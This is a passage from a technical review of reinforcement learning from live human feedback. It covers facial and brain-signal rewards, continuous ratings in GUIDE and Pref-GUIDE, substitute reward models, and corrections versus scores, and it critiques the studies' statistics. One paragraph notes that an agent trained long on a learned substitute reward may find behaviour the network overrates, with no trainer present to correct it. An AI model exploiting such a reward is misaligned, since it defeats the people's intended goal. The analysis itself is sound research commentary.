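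The faces were hard to read. Six of the researchers watched recordings in which the objects were disguised and tried to rank the three objects by value. On average they put about 60% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and only one of the six clearly beat chance. The network also did significantly better than chance on recordings it had not been trained on (p = 0.0024).

Smiles were common but had little to do with whether an event was good or bad, which undermines the rule in the robot car's program. Frowns were more informative, though reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked much alike. The researchers also trained networks to predict an action's value or advantage from people's faces, but these did no better than always guessing the average. They suspect the labels caused this, because consecutive moments can have different labels while the face hardly changes.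 The experiment therefore doesn't show whether involuntary reactions express the advantage, as COACH assumes deliberate feedback does.

Reactions were also less regularly timed than key presses. They tended to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Some came early because an observer can see the bus heading for a parked car before it hits. The usual credit windows cover only the time before a reaction, so they would credit these early reactions to the wrong events.

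In a live test, ten new people watched the bus while the program used their reactions to update its beliefs about which objects were valuable. Nine of the ten agents earned more than a random agent would, and in seven sessions the program ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. Inferring a ranking was much easier than learning a policy from nothing, because three objects have only six possible rankings and the program could already work out how to drive for each. The test was also informal. Because of the pandemic, the researchers recruited friends, who took part unpaid at home.

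Cui and colleagues also applied the network to reactions from 14 people who had watched a robot arm sort cans for recycling. Averaged over all 14, its scores ranked eight arm movements fairly well (rank correlation 0.70, p = 0.034). This suggests that the mapping transfers between tasks, but the result needed many observers, all of whom had also provided training data for the network.

### Error signals in the brain

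Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When a person notices an error, their brain involuntarily produces a characteristic pattern called an error-related potential, which EEG can record. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes a dip about 80 milliseconds after a mistake in a choice task, followed by a larger rise between 200 and 500 milliseconds.

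To detect the pattern in a single recording, researchers train a classifier, called a decoder. A person watches a robot that is programmed to make some mistakes. A program filters the signal, cuts out a second or two around each action and labels each piece "error" or "no error". After training on these pieces, the decoder can estimate the probability p that a new piece contains an error response.

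Kim, Kirchner and colleagues trained a robot live, using people's error-related potentials as its only reward. The person made a hand gesture, and the robot arm moved left, right or forward. The robot received a reward of 1 if the decoder detected no error-related potential and 0 if it did. Each choice had no effect on later ones, so the robot did not have to plan ahead.

Seven people trained a simulated arm and seven trained a real one. The decoder's balanced accuracy was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. This measure averages the share of errors the decoder caught and the share of correct actions it recognised. The simulated arm's actions were correct 89% of the time and the real arm's 92%. But the researchers had given the program a head start of three examples of each gesture with perfect feedback.

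Even an accurate decoder gives many false alarms once the robot is usually right. With the simulated arm, the decoder caught 95% of errors and recognised 86% of correct actions. If 10 of every 100 actions are wrong, it flags nine or ten of them but also about 13 of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of the punishments are mistaken. The robot can still learn if the mistakes are random, because they average out when it repeats a choice.

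A weaker decoder may still limit what the agent learns. *Error-Related Potentials in Reinforcement Learning-Based Brain-Machine Interfaces*, a 2022 review, describes a system that learned to recognise when a person wanted to open or close a hand. Over four sessions, its accuracy rose from chance towards that of its error decoder, which was 68.8% for people without an injury and 64.2% for people with spinal cord injuries. Achanccaray and colleagues reviewed 13 human-robot studies, all done in laboratories, and found average detection accuracies between 54% and 87.2%.

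The decoder also needs calibration. In Kim, Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, each person first watched 360 actions, which took 24 minutes with the simulated arm and 48 with the real one. Teaching the robot then took only 12 minutes. Calibration worked less well for two of the seven people with the real arm, for whom the decoder missed about half of the errors. The researchers also didn't know when during a movement a person would notice that it was wrong, so they had to search for time windows that worked.

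### Training a robot arm with recorded brain signals

Two studies from the same laboratory tried a harder task, in which a simulated robot arm had to carry an object past obstacles. They are Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, and Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. The environment reward was sparse, covering only success and collisions. Kim, Shin and Jang added the decoder's output to it:

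r = r_env + α(0.5 − p),

where α is the weight on the brain signal. If the decoder gives an 80% probability of an error, the added term is −0.3α. With α at 0.3, this lowers the reward by 0.09. At a probability of 50%, it adds nothing.

| Weight on the brain signal | Success rate (± spread) | Mean collisions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (sparse reward alone) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 |
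| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 |

The spreads are much larger than the differences between the success rates, but the effect could still be real, because success rates vary widely when an agent either masters a task or fails at it. If the spreads are standard deviations and each row covers 60 runs, the gain from 0.22 to 0.37 is about twice its standard error. With ten runs per row, the gain could easily be due to chance. The best of five weights is also likely to look better than it is. Kim, Shin and Jang conclude that small to moderate weights reduced collisions, but collisions were higher on average at weights of 0.1 and 0.2 than with no brain signal.

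Kim, Shin and Lee used 1 − p as the reward from the brain signal. Late in training, their agents succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% for sparse reward alone and 54% for a detailed reward written by hand. Of the three weights they tried, the highest, 0.7, worked best, whereas in the other study the highest weight gave the worst success rate. The formulas may partly explain this, since 1 − p is never negative, but a designer can learn little from the two studies about what weight to choose.

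Nobody watched the simulated arm in either study. Both studies ran their decoders on a public recording of 12 people who had watched a real robot, and neither paper explains how the program matched the recorded responses to the simulated arm's movements. If the program played the responses in order, they were unrelated to what the arm was doing. If it played an error response whenever the arm did something wrong, a rule written by the researchers determined which movements were wrong, and the recordings only added realistic noise. Either way, the results don't show that a person's reactions could have taught the arm.

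Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) also trained their agents on recordings in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*. The agents learned to interpret imagined hand movements, but their reward came from the known correct answers, as if error detection were perfect. The researchers also recorded brain signals from 30 people playing a snake game, but excluded nine because of noisy data or too much movement.

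### Blood flow as a slower signal

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) measures changes in blood flow by shining infrared light into the front of the brain from a headband. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but its signal lags by five to seven seconds, so it is better suited to judging a stretch of behaviour than a single action.

In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* (2025), Santaniello, Russell and colleagues recorded brain signals from 25 people as they watched or controlled agents in three simulated tasks. They trained decoders to distinguish good from bad performance but did not train an agent. They scored the decoders with F1, a measure of accuracy, and guessing scored 0.50.

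| Data used to train the decoder | F1 score |
|---|---:|
| The same person | 0.79 |
| A group that includes the person | 0.61 to 0.72 |
| Other people only | 0.44 to 0.54 |
| Other people, plus a fifth of the person's data | 0.52 to 0.57 |

Without data from the person being tested, the decoders performed close to chance, and a little calibration helped only slightly. The higher scores may be inflated because the program cut the recordings into overlapping pieces, so some test pieces may have shared data with training pieces.

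In July 2026, Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used brain recordings from 21 people to help train a simulated robot arm. Each signal came from an action the person had watched or performed, which avoids the matching problem in the EEG studies. The arm learned partly from these recordings and partly from its own practice. Adding the decoded signal to the reward made little or no difference, as in Knox and Stone's pole task. But using it to adjust the estimated action values clearly sped up learning.

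When the researchers randomly changed more of the decoder's outputs, the benefit shrank. They interpret this as evidence that the brain signals caused the improvement. But they had trained the decoder on all the available participants' data, with labels showing how close each action was to a near-optimal policy. The decoder may have partly memorised those labels, and random changes would also shrink a benefit that came from memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the labels may not match the person's own judgement. If someone disliked an efficient movement because it came too close to them, the decoder would still be trained to rate it as good.

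### Surprise, distraction and consent

A key press is meant as a judgment of the agent, while a facial expression may be a reaction to something else. Cui and colleagues' observers sat in an isolated room and concentrated on the bus, but someone at home might frown at an email just as a robot vacuum goes past. Error-related potentials are ambiguous too, since people also produce them after their own mistakes.

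These potentials may also reflect surprise more than disapproval. Several experiments reviewed by Achanccaray and colleagues provoked them by making a robot stop or turn unexpectedly. If surprise alone can trigger them, a robot could be punished for finding a better but unfamiliar route. The signal might also be weak early in training, when mistakes are too common to be surprising. Most of the reviewed experiments avoided this by programming mistakes into only 20% to 35% of trials.

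Tired or bored trainers are also a problem when reward is read from the brain. Achanccaray and colleagues report weaker error-related potentials in people who were bored or busy with mental arithmetic. In the 2025 fNIRS experiment, participants found watching the agent less demanding than controlling it, but some described watching as "boring".

Trainers can choose not to press a button, but they have much less control over their faces and almost none over their brain signals. Cui and colleagues warn that someone could record people's reactions to advertisements or political messages without consent, and use them to infer beliefs or make the messages more persuasive. Their own participants consented to being recorded, but the researchers explained the purpose only afterwards, to avoid deliberate feedback. The owners of a household robot would know that it learns from their faces, and might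 start making expressions to teach or manipulate it.

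## Continuous feedback and learned substitutes for the trainer, 2024 to 2026

A trainer who presses buttons gives the program no feedback between presses. Facial expressions and brain signals can fill these gaps, but they are hard to interpret. In GUIDE, which Zhang and colleagues developed at Duke University and the US Army Research Laboratory in 2024, the trainer gives a continuous, deliberate rating. A neural network learns to imitate the trainer's ratings, so the agent can keep learning after the trainer has left.

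### A score for every step

The trainer holds the mouse pointer over a scale from −1 to 1 and moves it as their opinion of the agent changes. The program reads the scale at every step, about twice a second, so ten minutes of training produce roughly 1,200 scores. Zhang and colleagues expected this to capture finer judgements than two buttons and to distract trainers less, but they did not measure distraction.

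A pointer left in one place presumably keeps sending the same score, so the 1,200 scores may represent far fewer separate judgements. Asking for constant ratings could also lower their quality, as prompting seemed to do in Coroiu and colleagues' robot experiment.

GUIDE adds each of the trainer's scores to the environment reward for the same step. In one of its test tasks, Find Treasure, the agent has 15 seconds to reach a chest in a maze that it uncovers as it explores. It loses 1 point per step and gets 10 for reaching the chest. If the trainer gives 0.6 when the agent enters a new corridor and −0.5 when it turns back, the rewards for those steps become −0.4 and −1.5. Without the trainer, both rewards would be −1 and would not distinguish the better step until the agent happened to find the chest.

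The agent learns from these sums by deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard actor-critic algorithm in which the actor learns to choose the action with the highest estimate from the critic. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 30 steps away, at the end of a 15-second attempt, still counts for 74% of its value. GUIDE thus treats live reward as something to accumulate, which is the oldest interpretation of it.

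That reading caused endless loops in earlier programs, but the step penalty prevents them in Find Treasure. The trainer can add at most 1 per step and the penalty subtracts 1, so no loop can have a positive total. A designer using GUIDE without such a penalty would have to watch for loops again.

While the trainer is rating, GUIDE trains a separate network to predict each score from what the agent sees and does. It sets aside a fifth of the attempts to check that the network has not just memorised the rest. When the trainer leaves, the network supplies the scores. This network is a human reward model like TAMER's, except that GUIDE feeds the predictions to DDPG as reward.

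### Fifty untrained trainers

Zhang and colleagues tested GUIDE on their own software platform, *CREW*, which runs on a commercial game engine. A participant can watch and rate an agent, or take control of it, while the platform records their responses and, optionally, their eye movements and brain signals. Several people can take part at once on different computers, which allowed the researchers to complete their 50-person study of Deep TAMER within a week.

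The GUIDE study also had 50 participants, all adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Neither paper states whether the two studies used the same people. Each GUIDE participant received $20 and trained agents in Find Treasure, a simplified Bowling game and a hide-and-seek game in which the agent chases an opponent through a maze. The agents learned from screen images.

The researchers compared GUIDE with DDPG alone and with their continuous-action version of Deep TAMER. The original Deep TAMER chooses from a handful of actions by comparing the live reward it predicts for each, which is impossible when an action can be any point on a map. The adapted version has a second network that learns to output the action with the highest predicted live reward. Its trainers click to approve or disapprove.

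In the two maze games, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30 percentage points higher than DDPG's and up to 50 points higher than the adapted Deep TAMER's. These figures seem to refer to the 15 trainers who did best on a set of cognitive tests. For all 50 trainers, Zhang and colleagues report a lead of up to 40 points over Deep TAMER and a large but unquantified lead over DDPG. GUIDE also matched the programs that learned without a person after half as much training time. There was no comparable gain in Bowling.

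Part of the benefit came from exploration. After two minutes of feedback, GUIDE agents uncovered the Find Treasure maze faster than DDPG agents did. The difference had largely disappeared by the end of training, when DDPG agents had learned to explore too.

Comparing GUIDE with DDPG is a good test of whether a trainer helps, because both use the same learning algorithm. The comparison with Deep TAMER is harder to interpret, because GUIDE had the environment reward as well as the trainer and differed in the form of the feedback, the treatment of delay and the weight on future reward. Running GUIDE with ordinary approval and disapproval buttons would show how much the continuous scale contributes.

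### What the cognitive tests predicted

Before training their agents, participants took six short tests of six trials each. Zhang and colleagues looked for links between the test results and the agents' success in both the GUIDE study and the CREW study of Deep TAMER.

| Test | What the person did | Links the researchers emphasise |
|---|---|---|
| Eye alignment | Lined up a ball with a distant target by eye | None |
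| Reflex | Clicked when a yellow screen turned green | Hide-and-seek, in both studies |
| Theory of behaviour | Watched a moving ball and predicted where it would be a second later | Find Treasure, with Deep TAMER |
| Mental rotation | Found the one shape of three that was not a rotated copy of another | Overall success in both studies, and Find Treasure with Deep TAMER |
| Mental fitting | Found the one shape of three that fitted a given piece | Overall success in both studies, and Find Treasure with Deep TAMER |
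| Spatial mapping | Watched an agent move through a maze, then picked that maze out of three | Left out of the Deep TAMER analysis because nearly everyone did equally well |

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 7.522 between people's overall ranking on cognitive tests and the performance of the GUIDE agents they trained. This must be a misprint, since a correlation cannot exceed 1. If the reported p-value of 0.001 is correct, the correlation among 50 people would be about 0.45, with a plausible range from 0.2 to 0.65. Cognitive skill, as these tests measure it, would then account for about a fifth of the variation in the agents' performance.

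The evidence for links with particular tests is weaker. Comparing each of six tests with three task scores and a total score makes 24 comparisons, of which one or two would reach the usual threshold for significance by chance. With 50 people, a true correlation below about 0.3 would often go undetected. The scores are also coarse, because a test with six questions has only seven possible scores. The link between reflexes and hide-and-seek appeared in both studies, which makes it more credible if the participants were different people.

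Even a reliable correlation would not show that spatial skill makes someone a better trainer. People who play many video games might do well on the tests and also understand the agents better, and people who try hard on one part of a session probably try hard on the rest. The CREW researchers decline to draw a general conclusion from these results.

A larger problem is that each person apparently trained one agent per task. Deep reinforcement learning results vary between runs even with identical settings, so some trainers' agents may have done better by chance. The researchers could have measured this variation by having each person train several agents. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* dealt with part of the problem by training five reward models on each participant's ratings and a separate agent with each model.

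CREW's experiment had 50 participants, far more than the nine who trained the original Deep TAMER agents. Most of the recent robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 25. But CREW wrongly describes its experiment as the largest so far on training AI with live human guidance, since Li and colleagues' earlier museum study was much larger.

### Similar behaviour, different scores

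GUIDE's imitation of the trainer assumes that the person scores each action in each situation by a fixed rule. *Pref-GUIDE*, a 2025 paper from the same laboratory, tested this assumption on the recorded sessions. The researchers used a pretrained image network to turn three-frame clips of behaviour into lists of numbers, so that clips that looked alike were close together. If trainers followed a fixed rule, neighbouring clips should have had similar scores. Most trainers' scores showed no such pattern, although this was less obvious in Bowling.

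They also looked for near-identical pieces at least 100 steps (about 50 seconds) apart. In the examples they show from one trainer, the scores were very different. They suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first but later expect it to head for the goal. If so, the trainers' feedback was policy-dependent.

The evidence for inconsistent scoring is clearer than the evidence for changing standards. A distracted trainer who moved the pointer carelessly would produce the same pattern, as would one whose reaction time varied. The image network may also have missed details that mattered to the trainer. Plotting the difference between two scores against the time between them would help, because a gradual change of standard should make scores differ more as the gap grows, while careless errors should be equally common at any gap.

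### Comparing scores within five seconds

Pref-GUIDE deals with the problem by comparing scores only within a short stretch of a session. It takes ten consecutive scores, which cover five seconds, and compares all 45 pairs. In each pair, the behaviour with the higher score counts as preferred. If the two scores differ by less than 5% of the range, or 0.1 on GUIDE's scale, the program records a tie.

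Suppose that early in training a person gives 0.6 to exploring and 0.2 to standing still. Later they expect more, and give 0.1 to exploring and −0.3 to standing still. A network trained to predict these scores gets two different targets for exploring, and the later score for exploring is lower than the early score for standing still. Within each five-second window, however, exploring scores higher than standing still.

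The program then fits a reward function to the comparisons with the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for recorded clips. If P is the predicted probability that the person prefers piece A to piece B, training minimises

−[y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)],

where y is 1 if A won, 0 if B won and 0.5 for a tie. A tie therefore pushes the two rewards towards each other.

The window moves forward one score at a time, so most pairs appear in several windows. A ten-minute session contains about 10,800 different pairs, which the program counts about 53,600 times. Two scores half a second apart share nine windows, while two scores four and a half seconds apart share one. The method therefore gives the most weight to comparisons between nearby moments, which differ least. These comparisons are also the most sensitive to an error in the assumed reaction delay, because a shift of half a second can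 reverse them.

Another drawback is that the program discards the overall level of the scores. A window in which all scores fall between 0.7 and 0.9 can produce the same comparisons as one in which they fall between −0.9 and −0.7. The reward function can recover some of this information if similar behaviour appears in different windows and links them.

### Fifty models and a vote

A second version, Pref-GUIDE Voting, combines the judgements of all 50 trainers. It fits a separate reward function to each person's comparisons. Each function then votes on every pair of behaviours, and the average vote becomes the new label. If 30 functions rank A higher, 10 rank B higher and 10 are neutral, the label is (30 + 5) / 50 = 0.7. A final reward function learns from these labels.

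The researchers took agents that people had trained with GUIDE and continued training them without a person, for 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze game. They compared the new reward functions with GUIDE's original imitation of the trainer. In the maze games, they also compared them with an expert-written reward for exploring until the target came into view and then for moving closer to it.

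With agents from the top 15 trainers, the single-person version of Pref-GUIDE did better than GUIDE in all three tasks. With agents from all 50 trainers, it did slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure, so it can't make up for poor feedback. The voting version did best with both groups and beat the experts' reward in both maze games. Zhang and colleagues had treated that reward as an upper limit for GUIDE, but a different expert reward might have worked better.

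Voting also used much more human effort. GUIDE and the single-person version each needed ten minutes of feedback, while fifty people rating an agent for ten minutes each takes more than eight hours in total. An expert might write a good reward for a maze in less time than that. The effort is easier to justify if many later agents can use the result, or if nobody knows how to write a suitable reward.

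The trainers had all received the same goal, which also favours a vote. If some people wanted a household robot to work quickly and others wanted it to keep its distance, averaging their feedback could produce a robot that suits neither group.

Further tests with the top 15 trainers support the main design choices. The single-person version did worse when the program compared scores across the whole session, and when it stopped treating small differences as ties. The first result is indirect evidence that people are more consistent over a few seconds than over ten minutes. The voting version did worse when it recorded only which side had the majority, without the size of that majority. In the maze games, voting also did better than training one reward function on everyone's comparisons. The paper is inconsistent about Bowling. It states that voting was best in all three tasks, but also that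 the pooled data did better in Bowling.

Voting performed about equally well with agents from the top 15 trainers and with agents from all 50. The researchers attribute this to the vote cancelling out individual errors. But their description of the method implies that all 50 reward functions voted in both cases. If so, the two groups of agents learned from the same voters and differed mainly in their first few minutes of training, so their results should be similar.

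The researchers also counted how often each group voted with the majority. The top 15 trainers, who make up 30% of the total, cast 29.9% to 31.0% of the majority votes, depending on the task. The bottom 15 cast 29.0% to 30.0%. People with high test scores therefore agreed with the majority only slightly more often than everyone else, if at all. This is surprising if their feedback was much better, although the groups could agree on most easy comparisons and still differ on the few that matter.

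All of these results come from recorded feedback. This is a reasonable way to test what happens after the trainer leaves, since nobody would be watching then, but it can't show how people would have responded to the agents that Pref-GUIDE produced. Someone who saw an agent improve for another 50 minutes might have raised their standards again, and the reward function could not reflect that change.

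### How far to trust a substitute

Zhang and colleagues give little evidence that GUIDE's imitation resembles the trainer. They show its scores on two new attempts. In one, the agent did not reach its target, and every score lay between −0.41 and −0.27. In the other, it succeeded, and the scores lay between 0.17 and 0.28. The imitation separated the good attempt from the bad one but hardly distinguished between the steps within each. They also did not test agents that continued on environment reward alone after the trainer left, so the study doesn't show how much the imitation helped.

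*TellOnce* (2026), which uses a simulated user to correct coding agents, includes a more thorough check. It compares the simulated user's decisions with 790 judgements by five researchers, none of which had been used to build it. The simulated user objected in 95% of the cases where the researchers had, and stayed silent in 94% of the cases where they had. But its objections expressed the preference the researchers had in mind only 67% of the time.

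A similar comparison for GUIDE would need people to rate new attempts by the later agents, because those are the attempts the substitute scores. A network trained on ten minutes of clumsy behaviour may be unreliable once the agent becomes skilled. An agent that trains on the network's scores for much longer also has time to find behaviour that the network scores too highly, and no trainer is present to correct those scores.

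Other projects replace people with much larger models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) trains language models on the choices of a simulated person, which is a reward model built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the models it trains so that its choices would be complex, as human choices may be. *GoalLadder* (2025) uses no human ratings. Instead, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that can interpret images, compares two pictures of the agent's situation against a written goal. This spares people the work of rating, but they have to describe what they want in words, and live reward is most useful when people can't do that.

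Substitutes can also be more consistent than people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that people often gave different ratings to behaviour that earned similar environment reward, whereas simulated raters did not. The CREW platform includes simulated trainers that follow hand-written rules, but its developers recommend them only for debugging a program before people test it.

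*CueLearner* (2025) describes imitating the teacher as more scalable than using a person's input directly, because the imitation can also evaluate situations the person never saw, though nobody has checked its evaluations of those situations.

### One person and several robots

Live reward becomes harder to interpret when one person supervises a team. If three robots chase an opponent and the trainer approves, the program has to work out which robot and which action the approval was for. A single score for the whole team can also reward a robot that did nothing useful.

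Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Multi-Robot Collaboration from Single-Human Guidance*, avoided this by having a person take control of the robots instead of scoring them. An expert used CREW to watch a team play hide-and-seek against faster opponents, and could select any robot and click where it should go. The other robots followed a simple hand-written rule, such as chasing the nearest opponent. Switching between robots let one person demonstrate teamwork that would otherwise have needed several people.

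The robots first learned to imitate the hand-written rule from thousands of simulated games, then learned from 40 minutes of the expert's guidance. With three robots against three opponents, the best team won 84% of simulated games, compared with 36% for the rule alone. With real robots, it won 16 games out of 20, compared with 11 for the rule. Twenty games are too few to establish a difference of that size, but the best team also did better in simulation.

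Some of the improvement came without the expert's help. In games of four against four, the hand-written rule won 49% of the time. A network that learned from the rule's games to predict a robot's position several steps ahead won 81%. Further training on the expert's guidance did not improve this network, but it did improve one that had also learned to predict what the robot's teammates would do.

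In *M3HF* (2025), a person comments in words on a team of simulated agents, at most five times during training. The program interprets each comment for each agent and changes that agent's reward function accordingly. Unlike a key press, a comment can name the agent it is about, but five comments can't correct individual actions as they happen.

Mattson (2026) writes in *Multi-Robot Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers have yet to fully extend learning from demonstrations, corrections and preferences to groups of robots. The GUIDE researchers plan to let people communicate in other ways, and Duke Pratt School of Engineering's *Training AI through Human Interactions Instead of Datasets* mentions language, facial expressions and hand gestures. With a group of robots, a trainer could at least point to the one they were approving of.

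## Live reward compared with corrections and take-overs

A person who sees a robot going wrong can intervene instead of scoring it, either by taking control or by correcting its action. Relative feedback is a milder kind of correction in which the person gives a direction for improvement, such as "more to the left", without specifying the exact action.

Relative feedback and take-overs require more of the trainer than scoring does. To score an action, a trainer only has to recognise whether it was good. To give relative feedback, they must know which way to change it. To take over, they must know what to do, be able to do it with the controls provided, and start in time.

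In return, the robot gets more information. An approving button press gives at most a sign or a size, and only for the action the robot took. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) measures the difference in bits. If a robot has eight possible actions, naming the right one provides log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while a yes or no provides at most 1 and often less. If only one of the eight actions is right and the robot chooses at random, approval comes one time in eight and each disapproval rules out only one action, so the average is about 0.54 bits.

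### Recommending an action or judging it

Bignold and colleagues had twenty students train the car in Mountain Car. Ten approved or disapproved of its last action, and ten recommended left or right for its next one. Both groups had half a second per step to press one of two keys. The students who recommended actions gave advice on more than twice as many steps (p = 0.04), and their advice was almost twice as accurate.

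The researchers think reaction delay caused much of the difference in accuracy. In Mountain Car, the best action is usually the same from one step to the next, so a recommendation that arrives a step late is probably still right. An untrained car keeps changing its action, so late approval often goes to the wrong action. This explanation is supported by the fact that recommendations were least accurate near the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. The explanation also suggests that recommendations would lose much of their advantage in a task where the right action changes at every step.

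The statistics are less convincing for the other results. Bignold and colleagues counted any p-value up to 0.1146 as significant, exactly the p-value for their finding that people who recommended actions thought the car followed their advice better. They also cite the Advise experiments as evidence that recommendations teach faster than scores. But the simulated trainer in those experiments labelled actions right or wrong, so the experiments compared different ways of using scores.

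In another experiment, reported in *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018), 24 people with little or no experience of machine learning each trained two agents by voice in a simple grid game. One agent learned from praise and criticism, and the other from instructions such as "move left". People found the agent that took instructions less frustrating and more intelligent. One participant said of the agent that learned from praise and criticism, "I felt powerless to direct future actions", including when it was about to jump into a radioactive pit.

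The agents used different learning algorithms, which may have contributed to these opinions. In a follow-up, 24 people trained four agents that all took instructions. They found the one that waited two seconds before obeying the most frustrating. Some of the frustration with scoring may therefore come from waiting for a visible effect.

### Scores and corrections on a robot arm

The most useful comparison for someone deciding how to spend their time comes from Chisari, Welschehold and colleagues (2021), in *Correct Me if I am Wrong*. Twelve people trained a simulated robot arm, using a gamepad to score or correct it. The arm had a camera on its wrist and chose a movement twenty times a second. Every method started with the same ten demonstrations and continued for 100 attempts. The researchers compared four ways of using the person's input:

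- Scoring only: the arm learns to repeat the actions the person marked as good.
- Corrections only: it copies the person's corrections and ignores everything else. This method is called HG-DAgger.
- Corrections and the rest: it also repeats whatever the person left uncorrected.
- Corrections and scoring: it does the same, but the person can mark bad stretches for the program to discard.

The table gives the success rate after training and, in brackets, the minutes of training.

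| Task | Demonstrations alone | Scoring only | Corrections only | Corrections and the rest | Corrections and scoring |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Close a microwave | 78% | 81% (22) | 74% (21) | 88% (19) | 92% (18) |
| Push a button | 25% | 41% (24) | 80% (19) | 92% (17) | 94% (16) |
| Take a lid off a pan | 28% | 42% (29) | 71% (24) | 80% (22) | 91% (21) |
| Unplug a charger | 20% | 32% (26) | 66% (20) | 81% (19) | 90% (19) |

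Averaged over the four tasks, the success rate rose by about 0.4 percentage points per minute with scoring only, 1.7 with corrections only and 2.9 with both.

The combined method assumes that the arm is doing well until the person presses a button, so silence counts as approval. It trains the policy to minimise

−q ln π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action and q is its weight. Ordinary steps have a weight of 1 and discarded steps a weight of 0. Corrected steps have a weight equal to the number of uncorrected steps divided by the number of corrected ones. If the person corrects a fifth of the steps, each correction counts four times as much as an ordinary step, so that the more common uncorrected steps do not drown it out.

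Chisari and colleagues blame the poor results of scoring partly on imprecise timing, but their scoring method was also weak. It only discarded bad actions, whereas TAMER or COACH would try to make them less likely. And because training did not include random exploration, the person had nothing to approve if the arm never moved the right way by itself. The experiment therefore shows that corrections beat this simple use of scores, but not that they beat every method of learning from live reward.

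It also shows that scoring can be useful alongside corrections. People marked only 1% to 7% of steps as bad, yet all of them said this helped when they could not correct the arm, for example because it had knocked an object out of reach or twisted into a position that was hard to recover from. Less skilled trainers benefited most. The gain over the method that kept all uncorrected steps was between 2 and 11 percentage points, which is small compared with the variation between trainers.

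### "More to the left"

Relative feedback needs only a few buttons, as scoring does. *CueLearner* trains a neural network to predict which way, and how far, a person would want to change an action. The program then applies the prediction repeatedly:

a ← a + φ(s, a),

where a is the action and φ(s, a) is the predicted change. In one task, a four-legged robot has to walk to a goal without hitting anything, and each "clockwise" or "anticlockwise" label stands for a turn of 20 degrees. If the robot is about to head 60 degrees too far anticlockwise, three predicted changes put it on course. During training, the program corrects the robot in every second attempt, so that it still explores by itself in between.

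With simulated trainers, the walking robot learned from 350 to 500 labels of relative feedback but needed almost ten times as many scores. In a billiards game, 500 to 1,000 relative labels cut the training needed by about a third, and it took five times as many scores to get the same benefit. Scores are less efficient partly because most random actions are wrong. The simulated scorer approved of any walking direction within 20 degrees of the right one, so a random direction had about a one in nine chance of approval. The other eight times, the robot learned only that this direction was bad, whereas relative feedback would have shown it which way to turn.

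The researchers then gave the labels themselves, and collected 500 in less than 40 minutes. At that pace, ten times as many scores would take more than six hours. A person might give scores faster than labels, but would have to give them ten times as fast to finish in the same time.

Both tasks suit relative feedback because they involve choosing a single direction. Someone correcting a robot arm with several joints would also have to specify which part of the movement to change. In the walking task, demonstrations required 50 to 100 labels, fewer than relative feedback, so a person who can easily steer the robot may do better to give demonstrations.

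### The effort of each kind of input

Chisari and colleagues did not measure workload, but corrections can be physically demanding when people have to move a real robot by hand. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), twelve people who did this rated the physical demand at 31.7 on average, while another twelve who chose between examples of robot behaviour rated it at 3.8. The second group was comparing examples, not scoring live, but pressing a button to give a score is presumably no more tiring.

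*Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, 2021) compared the mental effort of four ways of teaching. In the study, 72 people taught a simulated spacecraft to land by flying it themselves, giving videos a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two videos, and marking the best part of a video. They found marking the best part the most demanding and frustrating. Their ratings of mental effort did not differ significantly between flying and giving a thumbs up or down, but they reacted more slowly to a second task while flying, which suggests that flying took more attention. They still preferred flying to the other three methods.

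This weakens the argument that scoring is easier because it requires fewer key presses. However, the participants scored whole videos after watching them, and the spacecraft had only four controls. Scoring every action live could be more demanding, and flying something more complicated certainly would be.

### Learning from take-overs that come late

A take-over provides actions to copy, and it also implies that the person disapproved of what the robot was doing. RLIF, a 2024 method, turns that disapproval into live reward by penalizing what the robot did just before the person stepped in. This raises the familiar problem of how far back to apply the penalty.

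Late take-overs make this harder. If someone grabs the wheel just before a car hits a tree, the program gets an example of how to avoid the tree but not of how to stay on the road. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect with a simulated humanoid robot and a simulated expert. They trained the same copying method on equal amounts of expert data, varying the average delay before the expert stepped in. The robot scored 4,165 when the expert stepped in early, 3,714 with a medium delay and 3,343 with a long one.

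In their October 2026 method, the person rates how late each take-over came on a four-level scale. Level 1 means they stepped in after a minor mistake, level 2 that a crash was coming within ten steps, level 3 that only immediate action could prevent one, and level 4 that it was too late. The program uses these levels to compare 30-step stretches of driving. If the person steps in at level 3 during one stretch and leaves another alone in a run where they would have stepped in at level 2, the first stretch must have been worse. If they step in at level 1 and leave another stretch alone at level 3, the program draws no conclusion, because they may have tolerated worse driving in the second.

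The program learns a cost for each action from these comparisons, using the same formula that Pref-GUIDE uses to learn rewards. It then trains the car to copy the person's driving and avoid actions with a high cost.

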